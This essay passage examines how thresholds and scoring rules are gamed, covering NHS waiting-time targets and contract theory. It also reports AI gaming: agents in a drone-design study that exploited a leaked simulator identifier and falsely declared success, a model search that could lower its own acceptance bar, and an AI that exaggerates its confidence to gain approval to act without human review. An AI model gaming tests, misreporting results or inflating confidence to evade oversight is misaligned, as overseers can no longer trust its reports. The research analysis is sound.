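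Agents have also found shortcuts that nobody planted. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to design drones that would survive a mission. A design won if its survival rate passed a threshold. Agents with access to software tools probed the simulator and worked out the hidden scenario from an identifier that the researchers had left exposed. This raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points in the affected trials, until the researchers closed the leak. In 39 sessions, agents declared success for designs whose measured survival was well below the threshold.

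Even the legitimate wins were often weak evidence of understanding. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for explaining what caused the drones to survive, and the explanations from winning sessions were hardly better. Most winners seem to have passed the threshold by trial and error. That wouldn't be gaming if the goal were a sturdy drone, but it is a problem here because the goal was to measure scientific reasoning.

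### A search that can lower its own bar

In all these cases somebody else sets the pass mark. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studies a search that can move it. A language model proposes trading strategies, tests them on past prices and keeps the best. Each strategy's score is its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by how much its returns vary. After a hundred attempts, the best score will probably be high through luck alone, so the search accepts a strategy only if it beats a bar that allows for luck:

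B = √V × K(N)

Here V is the variance of all the scores so far, and K(N) is a factor that grows slowly with the number of attempts, N. The more attempts there are and the more their scores vary, the luckier the best one is likely to be.

The rule is flawed because adding a mediocre strategy can lower the bar. Adding a score exactly at the average reduces √V by a fraction of about 1/(2N) and raises K(N) by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N), which is smaller once there are three or more attempts. Suppose a search has tried 30 strategies whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The bar is about 1.04, so the best strategy, at 0.9, fails. If the search then adds 30 strategies that score exactly the average, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and the bar to about 0.82, so the same strategy passes.

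Gençay derived this effect mathematically and then reproduced it with a script. He replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-average strategies into each. The bar fell by 0.18 in the median case. Setting a minimum for V in advance reduced the fall to about 0.05, and allowing the bar only to rise prevented it.

The evidence that a language model exploits the flaw by itself is much weaker. When GPT-4.1 could see the bar, a median of 69% of its strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not. With a bar that could only rise, the figure was 64%. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but each figure comes from three searches with one model, and the gap shrank when Gençay changed the definition of a near-copy. The flaw also let few bad strategies through. Of 37 searches that used some version of the bar, 36 reported nothing worth certifying,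 whereas all 16 searches without a bar reported a strategy.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The structure of a reward affects models much as it affects people. An executive whose bonus can't go below zero gains from gambling, and a model gains from guessing when wrong answers aren't penalized. In both cases, the designer can predict the exploit from the scoring rule alone.

People can have motives beyond the rewards a scoring rule offers, so a designer has to know what else they care about to predict what they will do. Teachers in New York probably inflated exam scores out of sympathy for pupils, and people in laboratory experiments have lied to reach goals that paid them nothing. Training, by contrast, responds only to the score, although a model's initial habits still matter because training can only strengthen behavior the model tries. In the medical study's wider experiments,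 one of the small models said "I don't know" to open-ended questions so rarely that rewarding that answer had little effect.

Punishment also affects people and models differently. A salesperson who can imagine being caught may never invent an order. In training, a penalty affects a model only after the model has cheated and the scoring program has detected it. If the program misses some kinds of cheating, penalizing the rest makes the undetected kinds relatively more rewarding. Models that adjust to a penalty stated in the question are somewhat closer to the salesperson, since they can respond to a penalty before they receive it.

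The largest practical difference between AI systems and people may be how fast they can learn to game a scoring rule. A salesperson on quarterly quotas gets four chances a year to learn how to game her bonus plan. He and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 questions five times over. Even with one answer to each question, a trick that the model tried only once in 10,000 answers would have come up about 15 times, and each success would have made the next more likely. Gençay's searches tested a hundred strategies in 28 to 80 minutes, for less than $7.

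## Can a threshold do good even when it is gamed?

A rule can do more good than harm even when people game it, as the Chinese insurance company's higher sales targets did. Hospital targets are harder to judge because their benefits are to patients' health. English hospitals have worked under waiting-time targets for over twenty years, and researchers have measured both the gaming and some of the benefits.

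### Two thresholds in one target

The best-known target applies to emergency departments, which the British call A&E (accident and emergency). It requires staff to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. Hospitals had to do this for 98% of patients from December 2004, and have had to do it for 95% since November 2010. The rule therefore has one threshold at four hours for each patient and another at 95% for each hospital.

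Between 2001 and 2005, the government gave NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulances in England's public health service, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how officials publicly named trusts with no stars as failing and put their chief executives at risk of dismissal. Trusts with three stars received public praise and more freedom.

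*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes the fines that came later. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95% target in any week paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed longer than four hours, though it earned only about $140 from an average emergency patient. A department with 1,000 patients a week would therefore owe nothing if 950 of them left within four hours, but $15,300 if 949 did. Yet interviews with managers, doctors and regulators suggested that hospitals tried to get as many patients as possible out within four hours each day. The four-hour threshold therefore probably affected daily work more than the 95% one.

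Under this rule, the hospital records a late case once a patient has stayed longer than four hours. It loses nothing more if the patient waits until the next morning.

### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Reported waits fell quickly under the star ratings. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in A&E, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. The rest of the United Kingdom also had targets, but didn't rank hospitals or punish failure in the same way. According to Bevan and Hood's figures, by March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. All four countries also had a target for ambulances to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but only England met it.

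This comparison suggests that the sanctions worked, at least on the reported figures. But the trusts themselves supplied much of the data, and Bevan and Hood describe three ways people game such targets.

Ratchet effects arise when next year's target depends on this year's result, as it did for Soviet factory directors. The English evidence for them is thin. Bevan and Hood cite one study, which was about hospitals' cost targets in the 1990s, not their waiting times.

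Thresholds draw performance towards the target from both above and below. Ambulance trusts aimed to answer 75% of calls within eight minutes, but not to exceed that figure. Some allegedly moved their depots from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people in time, while rural patients waited longer. It is hard to remove this threshold effect without creating a ratchet effect, in which trusts hold back because good results would raise their next target. A single national target avoids the ratchet effect but lets the best trusts slip. Basing each trust's target on its own past results keeps pressure on the best trusts but brings the ratchet effect back.

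Bevan and Hood found much more evidence of output distortion, meeting a target at the expense of something nobody measures. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Some A&E departments left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Another target limited the wait for a hospital bed to 12 hours, and some staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

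Some of these practices did much more harm than others. Extra staff gave patients faster care while the staff were there, and the gaming was in sending the staff away afterwards. Holding patients in ambulances only delayed the start of the clock and kept those ambulances from reaching other emergencies.

Some trusts also falsified their records. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of A&E patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misremember their waits, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real.

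### Did the four-hour target save lives?

The government introduced the four-hour target everywhere at once and had no systematic records of earlier waits, so researchers can't compare hospitals with and without it, or waits before and after it. Gruber and colleagues instead applied bunching estimation to 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Departures peaked sharply just before four hours, and the researchers used a window from 180 to 400 minutes. They also checked the last digits of the recorded times for signs that staff had made them up, and judged that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of the times.

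The table gives their main estimates. The version published in 2023 reports the same 21 minutes and 14%.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in the department, all patients between 180 and 400 minutes | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
| Time in the department, patients moved from after four hours to before | 59 minutes shorter |
| Tests per patient | up 4.6% |
| Chance of admission to a ward | up 4.6 percentage points (12%) |
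| Cost of care over 30 days | up about 5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | down 0.4 percentage points (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | down 3.1% |

Many of the extra admissions look like gaming. They did not lead to significantly more procedures or longer hospital stays overall, so doctors seem to have admitted some patients mainly to meet the time limit. The government still paid hospitals for these admissions. Even so, Gruber and colleagues estimate that each additional year of life cost about $43,000, assuming the benefit lasted only one year. British health authorities usually consider $28,000 to $42,000 good value.

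The effect on deaths is harder to estimate than the effect on waits, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving them to the early side of the threshold raises the death rate there even if nobody's health changes. Suppose 600 patients would have left in the last hour before the deadline without the target, and 2% of them would have died within a month. The target brings forward another 400, of whom 4% would have died. If faster care has no effect, 28 of these 1,000 patients die. If only 24 die, the target has prevented four deaths. That is 14% fewer than expected, the same size as the real estimate.

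This calculation assumes that the 400 are typical of the patients who would otherwise have stayed longer than four hours. If staff had picked out the healthier ones, it would overstate the benefit. Gruber and colleagues checked this using characteristics that the target couldn't change. The patients who moved were similar to the others in age and predicted risk of death. They had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. Staff also had little opportunity to choose, since only three or four patients were usually approaching the deadline at once. The records may miss some differences in severity, but these are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths.

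The method also assumes that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. When many patients were close to the deadline, new arrivals waited longer, but mainly those expected to stay more than three hours. This supports the assumption, although the researchers had no data from before the target to test it directly.

Faster care could explain why fewer patients died, but so could the extra admissions. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, waits and deaths both fell most for the most serious conditions under the target, while admissions rose by similar amounts in mild and serious groups. This is only weak evidence for faster care, because almost any improvement in care would prevent more deaths among sicker patients. But on days when the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions than on quieter days, shortened waits by at least as much, and was followed by about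 the same fall in deaths, which also suggests that faster care was the reason.

Deaths from strokes and respiratory diseases also fell, while deaths from cancer, where an hour in A&E should make little difference, did not change significantly. Shorter waits are therefore the most likely explanation. Gruber and colleagues call the evidence "highly suggestive" but say it is not proof. The extra tests may also have helped some patients. The evidence that the target reduced deaths is stronger than the evidence that shorter waits were the reason.

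The estimate compares hospitals with the same hospitals if the incentive had disappeared overnight, so it leaves out whatever patients gained from staff and computer systems hospitals had already brought in to meet the target. It also comes from a period when hospitals were close to 95%, which they no longer are.

### Prizes for a good March

The NHS last met the 95% standard for a full year in 2013–14. NHS England, the body that oversees the service, has since set lower interim targets, including 78% for both March 2025 and March 2026. It also offered trusts money for buildings and equipment, including £150 million tied to performance in 2024–25. Most of the prizes depended on the whole year, but one category depended on March 2025 alone, rewarding the ten trusts with the highest four-hour performance that month and the ten that had improved most since the previous March.

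Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle (2025) analysed the results in *Capital Incentive Schemes* for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the emergency doctors' professional body. One trust rose from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March, then had the steepest decline in the following months. Three trusts that had surged into the top ten dropped out in April, when their performance fell by 2.3 to 7.1 percentage points. A couple of others kept their gains.

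Such a pattern suggests that some trusts made a special effort for the month that counted, but it doesn't show what they did. A trust that paid for extra doctors in March gave its patients faster care that month, but one that rushed simple cases through while sicker patients waited may have done more harm than good.

The national effect is doubtful. Four-hour performance rose by 1.6 points between February and March 2025, compared with 3.3 points a year earlier, when NHS England had also offered money, and waits often ease as winter ends. Boothman and colleagues conclude that the national gain looks like a coincidence. Five months earlier, in a statement, RCEM's *March* (2025), Boyle had called the progress "most likely linked to the incentives scheme". Both views may be partly right, because a prize for the top ten gives a strong incentive to the few trusts that could win it and almost none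 to the rest. It can therefore change one trust's figures greatly while barely changing the average.

In March 2026 NHS England offered £80 million under stricter conditions. A trust could qualify if its major emergency department got 90% of patients out within four hours and kept fewer than 5% for 12 hours or longer. The trusts that had improved most on the four-hour measure could also qualify if they had fewer 12-hour waits.

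Suppose one bed becomes free and four patients need it. The table shows how much the trust's score would gain from giving the bed to each patient.

| Time the patient has waited | Four-hour measure only | With the 12-hour condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours 50 minutes | One fewer late case | One fewer late case |
| 6 hours | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| 11 hours 50 minutes | Nothing | One fewer 12-hour case |
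| 14 hours | Nothing | Nothing |

The new condition gives staff a reason to help someone approaching 12 hours, but still none to help someone who has passed it.

Nationally, 77.1% of patients left within four hours that March, just short of the 78% target, according to RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026). In major departments the figure was 64.1%, so most of them could not realistically reach 90% and could win money only for improvement. Just over 135,000 patients waited 12 hours or longer, compared with 137,070 in March 2025.

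The gains did not last on at least one measure. In March, 46,665 patients waited more than 12 hours for a bed after a doctor had decided to admit them. Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* reports 50,212 such waits in May, even though they usually peak in winter. National totals can't show whether the 12-hour condition stopped individual trusts from neglecting their longest waits. That would require comparing trusts competing for the money with similar trusts that were not.

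### Eighteen weeks on the waiting list

Since 2012, the target for planned treatment has been that at least 92% of the patients on a trust's waiting list should have been waiting less than 18 weeks. Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, tested whether too many trusts finished just above 92%. They found strong evidence of this from 2015–16 to 2019–20. The government had formally dropped its fines in 2017–18, so regulators' attention and the trusts' concern for their reputations seem to have been enough to sustain the effect. The effect disappeared in the pandemic, when the typical trust fell to 64% and almost none could reach 92%.

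Quinn and colleagues worry that trusts treat patients who are about to pass 18 weeks before those who have waited less or have already passed it. The NHS denied that trusts put targets before clinical need, according to the Sidmouth Herald. The spike is not enough to tell who is right, because it shows how many trusts finished just above 92%, not which patients they treated.

The worry is only half right. The target gives a trust a reason to pass over an urgent case that arrived recently, but no reason to abandon a patient who has already waited more than 18 weeks. Unlike a late patient in A&E, that patient counts against the trust every month until treatment begins. Suppose a list has 92 patients below 18 weeks and eight above, and one of the 92 is about to cross the line. If the trust treats that patient, 91 of the remaining 99 are below 18 weeks, or 91.9%. The figure is the same if it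 treats one of the eight instead, because the first patient then crosses the line. If it treats someone who has waited only five weeks, the figure drops to 90.9%.

The interim target for March 2026 was 65%, and the government paid for a "sprint" to reach it. Performance rose by 2.7 points in March alone. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health managers, found that 21 trusts improved over the year only because of that month, after their performance had fallen over the previous eleven. Barry Mulholland, a consultant on waiting lists, told the journal that this did not make the gains fake, but that normal improvement work could hardly have produced them.

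Trusts can also raise the percentage by taking names off the list. If 640 of 1,000 patients have waited less than 18 weeks, the trust is at 64%. Removing 20 of the long waiters without treating them brings it to 65.3%. This corrects the list if the entries were duplicates or the patients no longer wanted treatment, but it is gaming if they still needed it.

The published figures make it hard to tell which has happened. Nuffield Trust's *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS 'sprint'* (2026) explains that "unreported removals" are the gap between the list's expected size and its reported size. If a list starts the month at 1,000, gains 200 referrals and loses 180 completed cases, it should end at 1,020. If its reported size is 990, there are 30 unreported removals. In April 2026 NHS England published a breakdown of the reasons for removal, based on a snapshot of some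 of these patients. The Nuffield Trust welcomed it but said the statistics were still far from easy to interpret.

### Why 12-hour waits tripled

Four-hour performance has recovered a little since the pandemic, but very long waits have become much more common. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), 95.7% of patients left A&E within four hours in 2013–14, 70.8% in 2022–23 and 74.9% in 2025–26. Waits of 12 hours or more rose from about 3% before the pandemic to about 10% in 2025–26. In 2025 NHS England set its first numerical limit on these waits. The limit was 10%, close to the existing level, and hospitals met it.

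The four-hour target could have contributed to this rise, since it gives staff no reason to hurry once a patient is late. The lower interim targets make the problem worse. Only about 15% of A&E visits end in admission. If hospitals got everyone else out within four hours, they could keep every patient who needs admission waiting overnight and still meet a target of 78%, though not the original target of 98%.

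But four-hour performance fell by 25 points between 2013–14 and 2022–23. It should have held up if hospitals had merely moved effort from the longest waits to patients near the four-hour line, as teachers did with pupils near the pass mark. Hospitals were also running out of room, and a patient who needs a bed has to wait in A&E until one is free, whatever the target. Between 2011–12 and 2025–26, yearly admissions from A&E rose from 3.7 million to 4.8 million, while general hospital beds fell from about 106,000 to 103,000 and average occupancy rose from 87% to 92%. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave accounted for 14.7% of the days spent in hospital beds, sometimes because they had no care arranged at home.

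NHS England estimates that four-hour performance might return to 95% with 115,000 to 120,000 beds. The estimate relies on past patterns, but it suggests that the bed shortage matters a great deal.

The figures since the pandemic are more ambiguous. Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, four-hour performance rose from 72% to 74%, while 12-hour waits in major departments rose from 9.9% to 10.4%. Favouring quick cases would produce this pattern, but so would a change in who comes to A&E. Visits to minor-injury units, where about 96% of patients leave within four hours, grew by 8% that year, compared with 1% at major departments. This shift alone would have raised the national average by about half a percentage point. To separate gaming from crowding, researchers would need to know which patients got each free bed, but NHS England doesn't collect national data that would let it routinely follow patients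 through a hospital, according to the National Audit Office.

### Sanctions all year or money for a month

LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* reports that Gwyn Bevan later concluded that targets with sanctions can work if they accurately measure an important part of performance and are hard to manipulate. His examples include hospital waits and ambulance response times. He is less hopeful about policing, where the available measures only loosely reflect what matters.

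His own earlier evidence makes the second condition look doubtful, since trusts had manipulated both hospital waiting lists and ambulance times. The first condition may matter more. Unless a hospital falsifies its records or delays starting the clock, it has to move patients through A&E faster to meet a four-hour target, and faster care is the target's main purpose. Even when a doctor admits a patient just to stop the clock, the patient may see a specialist sooner.

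The emergency physicians have a strong case against the March schemes. James Gagg, a vice president of RCEM, said the schemes "often paper over the cracks" because departments can't move patients into beds that don't exist. In a month, a trust can hire temporary staff, but it can't build a ward or arrange lasting home care. The hospitals that Gruber and colleagues studied faced the target every week of the year and were close enough to 95% for extra effort to make a difference, so the study's results give little support to a prize for one month's performance.

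A new target can also revive old forms of gaming. Nuffield Trust's *Over 2 in 5 of most elderly patients wait over 12 hours* warns that pressure to stop treating patients in corridors could lead hospitals to leave them in ambulances outside, as some did under the star ratings. NHS England will at least judge its next interim target for four-hour waits, 85% by 2028–29, on the average for the whole year rather than on March alone.

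## Why use floors and thresholds if they are gamed?

A designer who expects gaming may still choose a floor or a threshold because the alternatives also have drawbacks. Linear pay gives people no reason to gamble or to move results between periods, but it exposes them to bad luck, and they want extra pay for that.

### Floors as insurance

Holmström points out that the principal bears the cost of any risk it puts on the agent, since it has to make the job attractive enough to accept. Suppose a salesperson values her pay at its square root, and is equally likely to earn 36 in a bad year or 144 in a good one. Her pay averages 90, but she would be just as happy with a guaranteed 81. If the firm raises her pay in bad years to 64 and lowers it in good years to 100, she is exactly as well off as before, and her average pay falls to 82. The higher floor saves the firm an average of 8 a year. But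 she now has less to gain from a good year, so she may not work as hard for one.

A floor does little harm to incentives where very bad results are no better evidence of carelessness than mildly bad ones. In Holmström's example, a householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes. The insurer should therefore have her pay a fixed deductible for each burglary and cover the rest of the loss. This assumes that she can't influence the size of the loss. A customer who claims for a television she never owned breaks that assumption, and because the insurer pays everything above the deductible, she gains the television's full value.

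Floors also affect who can take part. A trainee without savings can't compensate an employer for a bad year, so a job that required trainees to do so would attract only people with money. Bankruptcy law lets people start a business without risking everything they will ever earn. A generous starting reputation lets honest strangers begin trading, though cheats can get it back by taking a new name.

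### Rare but severe penalties

Thresholds can work well when luck has known limits. Suppose an agent's result is her effort plus a random amount between 0 and 10, and the principal wants an effort of 70. Any result below 70 then proves that she did less. As Holmström explains, the principal can pay a fixed wage for results of 70 or more and punish anything lower. An agent who does the work bears no risk, because her result can't fall below 70. If she slacks by one point, she has a 10% chance of being punished.

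Luck seldom has such clear limits. If it follows a bell curve, even a hard worker occasionally has a terrible result, so no result proves that she slacked. But terrible results are much more likely after slacking. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999) gives conditions under which a principal who contracts on results can get as close as it likes to what it could achieve by observing effort directly, usually by imposing an extreme penalty for extremely bad results.

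The table shows how such a penalty works. The agent averages 100 if she works hard and 90 if she slacks, with a standard deviation of 10 either way. Slacking saves her effort worth 1. For each line, the penalty is just large enough to stop her slacking.

| Penalty for results below | Chance for a hard worker | Chance for a slacker | Penalty needed | Average cost to a hard worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
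| 80 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 70 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.06 |
| 60 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | about 31,900 | 0.01 |

As the threshold falls, the penalty grows, but hard workers incur it so rarely that their average loss from it shrinks towards zero. The principal then has to pay them almost nothing extra to accept the risk.

In practice, limited liability rules out a penalty 31,900 times as large as the effort at stake. The principal would also need to know the probability of a result that a hard worker gets once in 3.5 million tries. Gaming is another problem, because the argument assumes that an agent heading for a terrible result can avoid it only by working harder. If she can falsify her result by a few points, she can slack all year and cheat only on the rare occasion when she would fall below the line. Because the penalty is so large, she would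 do almost anything to falsify the result when that happens.

### All or nothing

When the principal can't punish failure, it has to motivate the agent with rewards for success. In 1990 the economist Robert Innes modeled an entrepreneur who needs outside money and whose effort the investor can't observe. The entrepreneur and the investor care only about their average payoffs, and the entrepreneur can't receive less than zero.

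Suppose her business can produce 0, 100 or 200. If she works hard, the chances of these outcomes are 20%, 40% and 40%. If she slacks, they are 40%, 40% and 20%. The investor needs to receive 40 on average, and each contract in the table pays that much if she works hard.

| Contract | Her pay at 0 | Her pay at 100 | Her pay at 200 | Average if she works | Average if she slacks | Gain from working |
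|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of output | 0 | 66.7 | 133.3 | 80 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| Debt of 50 | 0 | 50 | 150 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

Her effort doesn't change the chance of producing 100, so paying her for that outcome gives her no reason to work hard. The all-or-nothing contract pays all the money for the outcome that hard work makes more likely. If hard work costs her 35, this is the only one of the three contracts that gets her to work hard. Innes found that a contract of this kind is best if limited liability is the only restriction.

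The contract assumes that neither side can tamper with the output, although both have good reason to. If the business produces 100, the entrepreneur can secretly borrow another 100, report an output of 200, collect all of it, repay the loan and keep 100 instead of nothing. If the business produces 200, the investor receives nothing and would gain 100 by sabotaging the business until output fell to 100.

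Innes therefore also looked for the best contract under which the investor's payment never falls as output rises. That contract is debt, which removes the jump in the entrepreneur's pay but keeps the floor, so she still has a reason to gamble. Many models of borrowing assume that contracts can't include bonuses that make the investor's payment fall. *Optimal Security Design under Asymmetric Information and Profit Manipulation* instead derives the conditions under which ruling out such bonuses is best.

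### Quotas, promises and grades

Similar reasoning applies to sales quotas. In the earlier example that included luck, a bonus of 100 for reaching 80 made each extra point worth 5 to an agent near the line. For a salesperson whose effort puts her at 80, a commission of 5 on every point would give the same incentive but would cost the firm an average of 400, compared with 50 for the bonus. The firm could recover the difference by cutting her salary, but limited liability rules that out if her salary is below 350.

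A commission that started only at 80 would save money too. Oyer (2000), in *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing*, shows that under certain assumptions about salespeople's preferences and the spread of sales, the best scheme is a single bonus for meeting a quota. The argument treats sales as the result of effort and luck. Larkin's software salespeople could also cut the price to change when a deal closed, which makes a quota bonus more expensive than it looks.

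But moving orders to the next quarter can occasionally help the firm. A salesperson who meets her quarterly quota in the second month has little reason to work in the third, unless she can save the new orders for then.

Another argument for thresholds applies when no court would enforce the bonus, so an employer could promise to reward good work and then keep the money. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) studies agreements that both sides keep only because they value the relationship. If losing a good employee would cost the firm 100, it will keep a promise to pay her up to 100, but she can't trust it to pay 200.

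The firm therefore has to get as much incentive as it can out of a limited bonus. Suppose luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the firm pays the full 100 for any result above the average, an extra point of effort is worth about 4 to an average employee. If the bonus instead rises steadily from 0 at 20 points below the average to 100 at 20 points above, an extra point is worth only about 2.4. Levin proves that when the firm can't observe effort, the best such agreement has just two levels of pay.

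A jump in reward at the line strengthens the incentive for honest effort near it, but also the incentive to falsify results. The firm could rely instead on a manager's judgement, which is harder to falsify than a sales count, and Levin's result still holds for subjective measures. But the employer can then game the agreement, because a manager who controls the bonus can save 100 by calling a good year a bad one.

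Teachers also have a limited reward to offer, since a grade can't go above full marks. Suppose an exam has two yes-or-no questions, and a student can learn the answer to each through effort that she counts as a loss of 0.3. If each question is worth 0.5, she expects 0.25 from guessing, so studying gains her only 0.25 a question, which is less than the 0.3 she loses in effort. Now suppose she gets 1 for answering both correctly and 0 otherwise. After subtracting effort, she expects 0.4 from studying both, 0.2 from studying one and guessing the other, and 0.25 from guessing both, so she studies both.

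Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, show that a threshold like this doesn't always work best. In their model, the better of two simple rules always achieves at least a fixed fraction of what the best possible rule would. One is the threshold, and the other adds up separate marks and cuts the total off at the limits of the scale. In the model, a student can learn the answers only by studying. If she could copy them, the threshold would give her full marks for no work.

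### When the answer must be yes or no

Some thresholds exist because a decision has only two outcomes, not to motivate anyone. A regulator must approve or reject a drug, and a lender must make or refuse a loan. However finely they grade the evidence, the decision has to change at some point, and applicants near that point have a reason to make their evidence look better.

The evidence is often a forecast by somebody who wants a particular answer. A principal can encourage honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives the honest forecast the best expected score. The Brier score, one of the best known, penalises the squared error. If an agent reports a probability r that a project will succeed, she loses (1 − r)² if it does and r² if it doesn't. If she believes the true probability is p, her average loss is

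p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports p. A lie of 0.1 therefore worsens her expected score by 0.01, and a lie of 0.2 worsens it by 0.04.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) examines what happens when a report scored for accuracy also determines whether the agent gets approval. In the main example, an AI system states how confident it is that its plan will succeed, and an overseer uses that report to decide whether the system may act without human review. The paper assumes that training rewards the system for both accuracy and getting permission.

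Suppose a successful project is worth 10 to the principal, a failed one is worth −15, and refusing a project is worth 0. The principal breaks even when the probability of success is 0.6, because 0.6 × 10 = 0.4 × 15. Suppose also that approval is worth 0.04 to each agent, in the same units as the accuracy score. If the principal approves every report of 0.6 or more, agents will exaggerate by up to 0.2 to reach 0.6, so the principal will approve everyone with a true probability above 0.4.

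No rule that bases approval on the reports can keep every report honest. An agent who exaggerates by 0.01 loses 0.0001 in accuracy. For honesty to remain the better choice, that lie can't raise the chance of approval by more than 0.0001/0.04, or a quarter of a percentage point. A report of 1 is a hundred such steps from a report of 0, so the chance of approval could rise by at most 25 points between them. But an agent can also lie in steps of 0.001, each of which loses a hundredth as much accuracy, and the same calculation then limits the rise to 2.5 points. Smaller steps reduce the limit towards zero, so if every report is to be honest, approval can't depend on the report at all.

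Straight-line approval distorts the reports less. If the chance of approval equals the report, every agent who has room to do so adds 0.02, which the principal can subtract. But a project with a true probability of 0.5 then has a 52% chance of approval, although the principal wants to refuse it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that if the prize is not too large, the best approval rule is never a straight line. A principal that wants good decisions therefore has to give some agents a reason to exaggerate.

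### A bar that allows for exaggeration

The principal can still make the right decisions by setting the bar higher. An agent at exactly 0.6 is willing to exaggerate until the loss of accuracy equals the value of approval. With the Brier score, the bar should therefore be at

0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8

The table shows the choice for agents on either side of the break-even point.

| True probability | Cost of reporting 0.8 | Gain after counting approval | What the agent reports | Decision |
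|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 0.0625 | −0.0225 | 0.55 | Refuse |
| 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.0175 | 0.80 | Approve |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.80 | Approve |
| 0.90 | No need to lie | 0.04 | 0.90 | Approve |

Everyone between 0.6 and 0.8 exaggerates and gets approval, which is what the principal wants. Everyone below 0.6 decides that approval isn't worth the lie. Every decision is therefore correct, even though an investigator would see a large cluster of reports at 0.8 and none between 0.6 and 0.8, which looks like gaming.

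The principal can set the bar without knowing how many good and bad projects there are, because the bar depends only on the break-even point, the prize and the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the bar changes to about 0.73 for the same break-even point and prize.

The bar can also be gradual. In this example, the decisions would be the same if the chance of approval rose evenly from zero at a report of 0.7 to 100% at 0.8. If it started to rise at 0.6, an agent at 0.59 would report 0.69 and have a 45% chance of approval. Lovén and Tarkoma find that small departures from the required steepness do very little harm. For the best rule available at each steepness, halving a small shortfall in steepness cuts the loss to about an eighth.

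### Where the raised bar fails

To set the right bar, the principal has to know what approval is worth to the agent. With a bar of 0.8, if approval is worth 0.09, agents will exaggerate by up to 0.3, and everyone above 0.5 will pass. If it is worth only 0.01, they will exaggerate by at most 0.1, and the principal will wrongly refuse everyone between 0.6 and 0.7. An agent who values approval at 0.04 needs a bar of 0.8, while one who values it at 0.09 needs a bar of 0.9, so no single bar is right for both. For an AI system, the value of approval depends on its training, so an overseer who didn't train it may have only a rough estimate.

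The prize also can't be too large. An agent who believes the probability is 0.6 but claims to be certain loses only 0.16 on average. If approval is worth 0.25, the bar given by the formula is 1.1, which no report can reach. The principal can then approve only reports of 1, and only with 64% probability, so that claiming certainty gains an average of 0.16 from approval. This still keeps out everyone below 0.6, but the principal loses 36% of the good projects.

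A floor under the accuracy score would also undo the effect of raising the bar. Suppose agents can't lose more than 0.5 for any forecast. An agent who believes the project has a 0.55 chance of success but reports 0.8 loses 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.5, instead of 0.64, if it fails. Her expected loss is 0.247, slightly less than the 0.2475 she would expect to lose by being honest. The lie that lost her too much in the table now loses her nothing compared with honesty, and it also gets her approval.

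Even when the decisions are right, the reports may mislead other people. An overseer who only needs to say yes or no can ignore the exaggeration, but a clinician who reads a risk score of 0.8 can't tell whether the true figure is 0.61 or 0.8. The exaggeration is also hard to detect from outcomes. Lovén and Tarkoma calculate that an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many observations to detect.

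### Paying for honesty

Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist, had earlier proposed adding to the score a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision. In the example, the principal could charge each agent 0.04 for approval. This would cancel the agent's gain from approval, so agents would report honestly and the principal could set the bar at 0.6. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every scheme that produces fully honest reports amounts to a proper score with such a charge.

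The charge and the raised bar lead to the same decisions, provided the prize is small enough for the bar to work. The charge also produces honest reports, which matters if anyone else relies on them. But the principal still has to know what approval is worth and be able to collect the charge. An AI system has no money of its own, and the overseer may not control the rewards used in its training.

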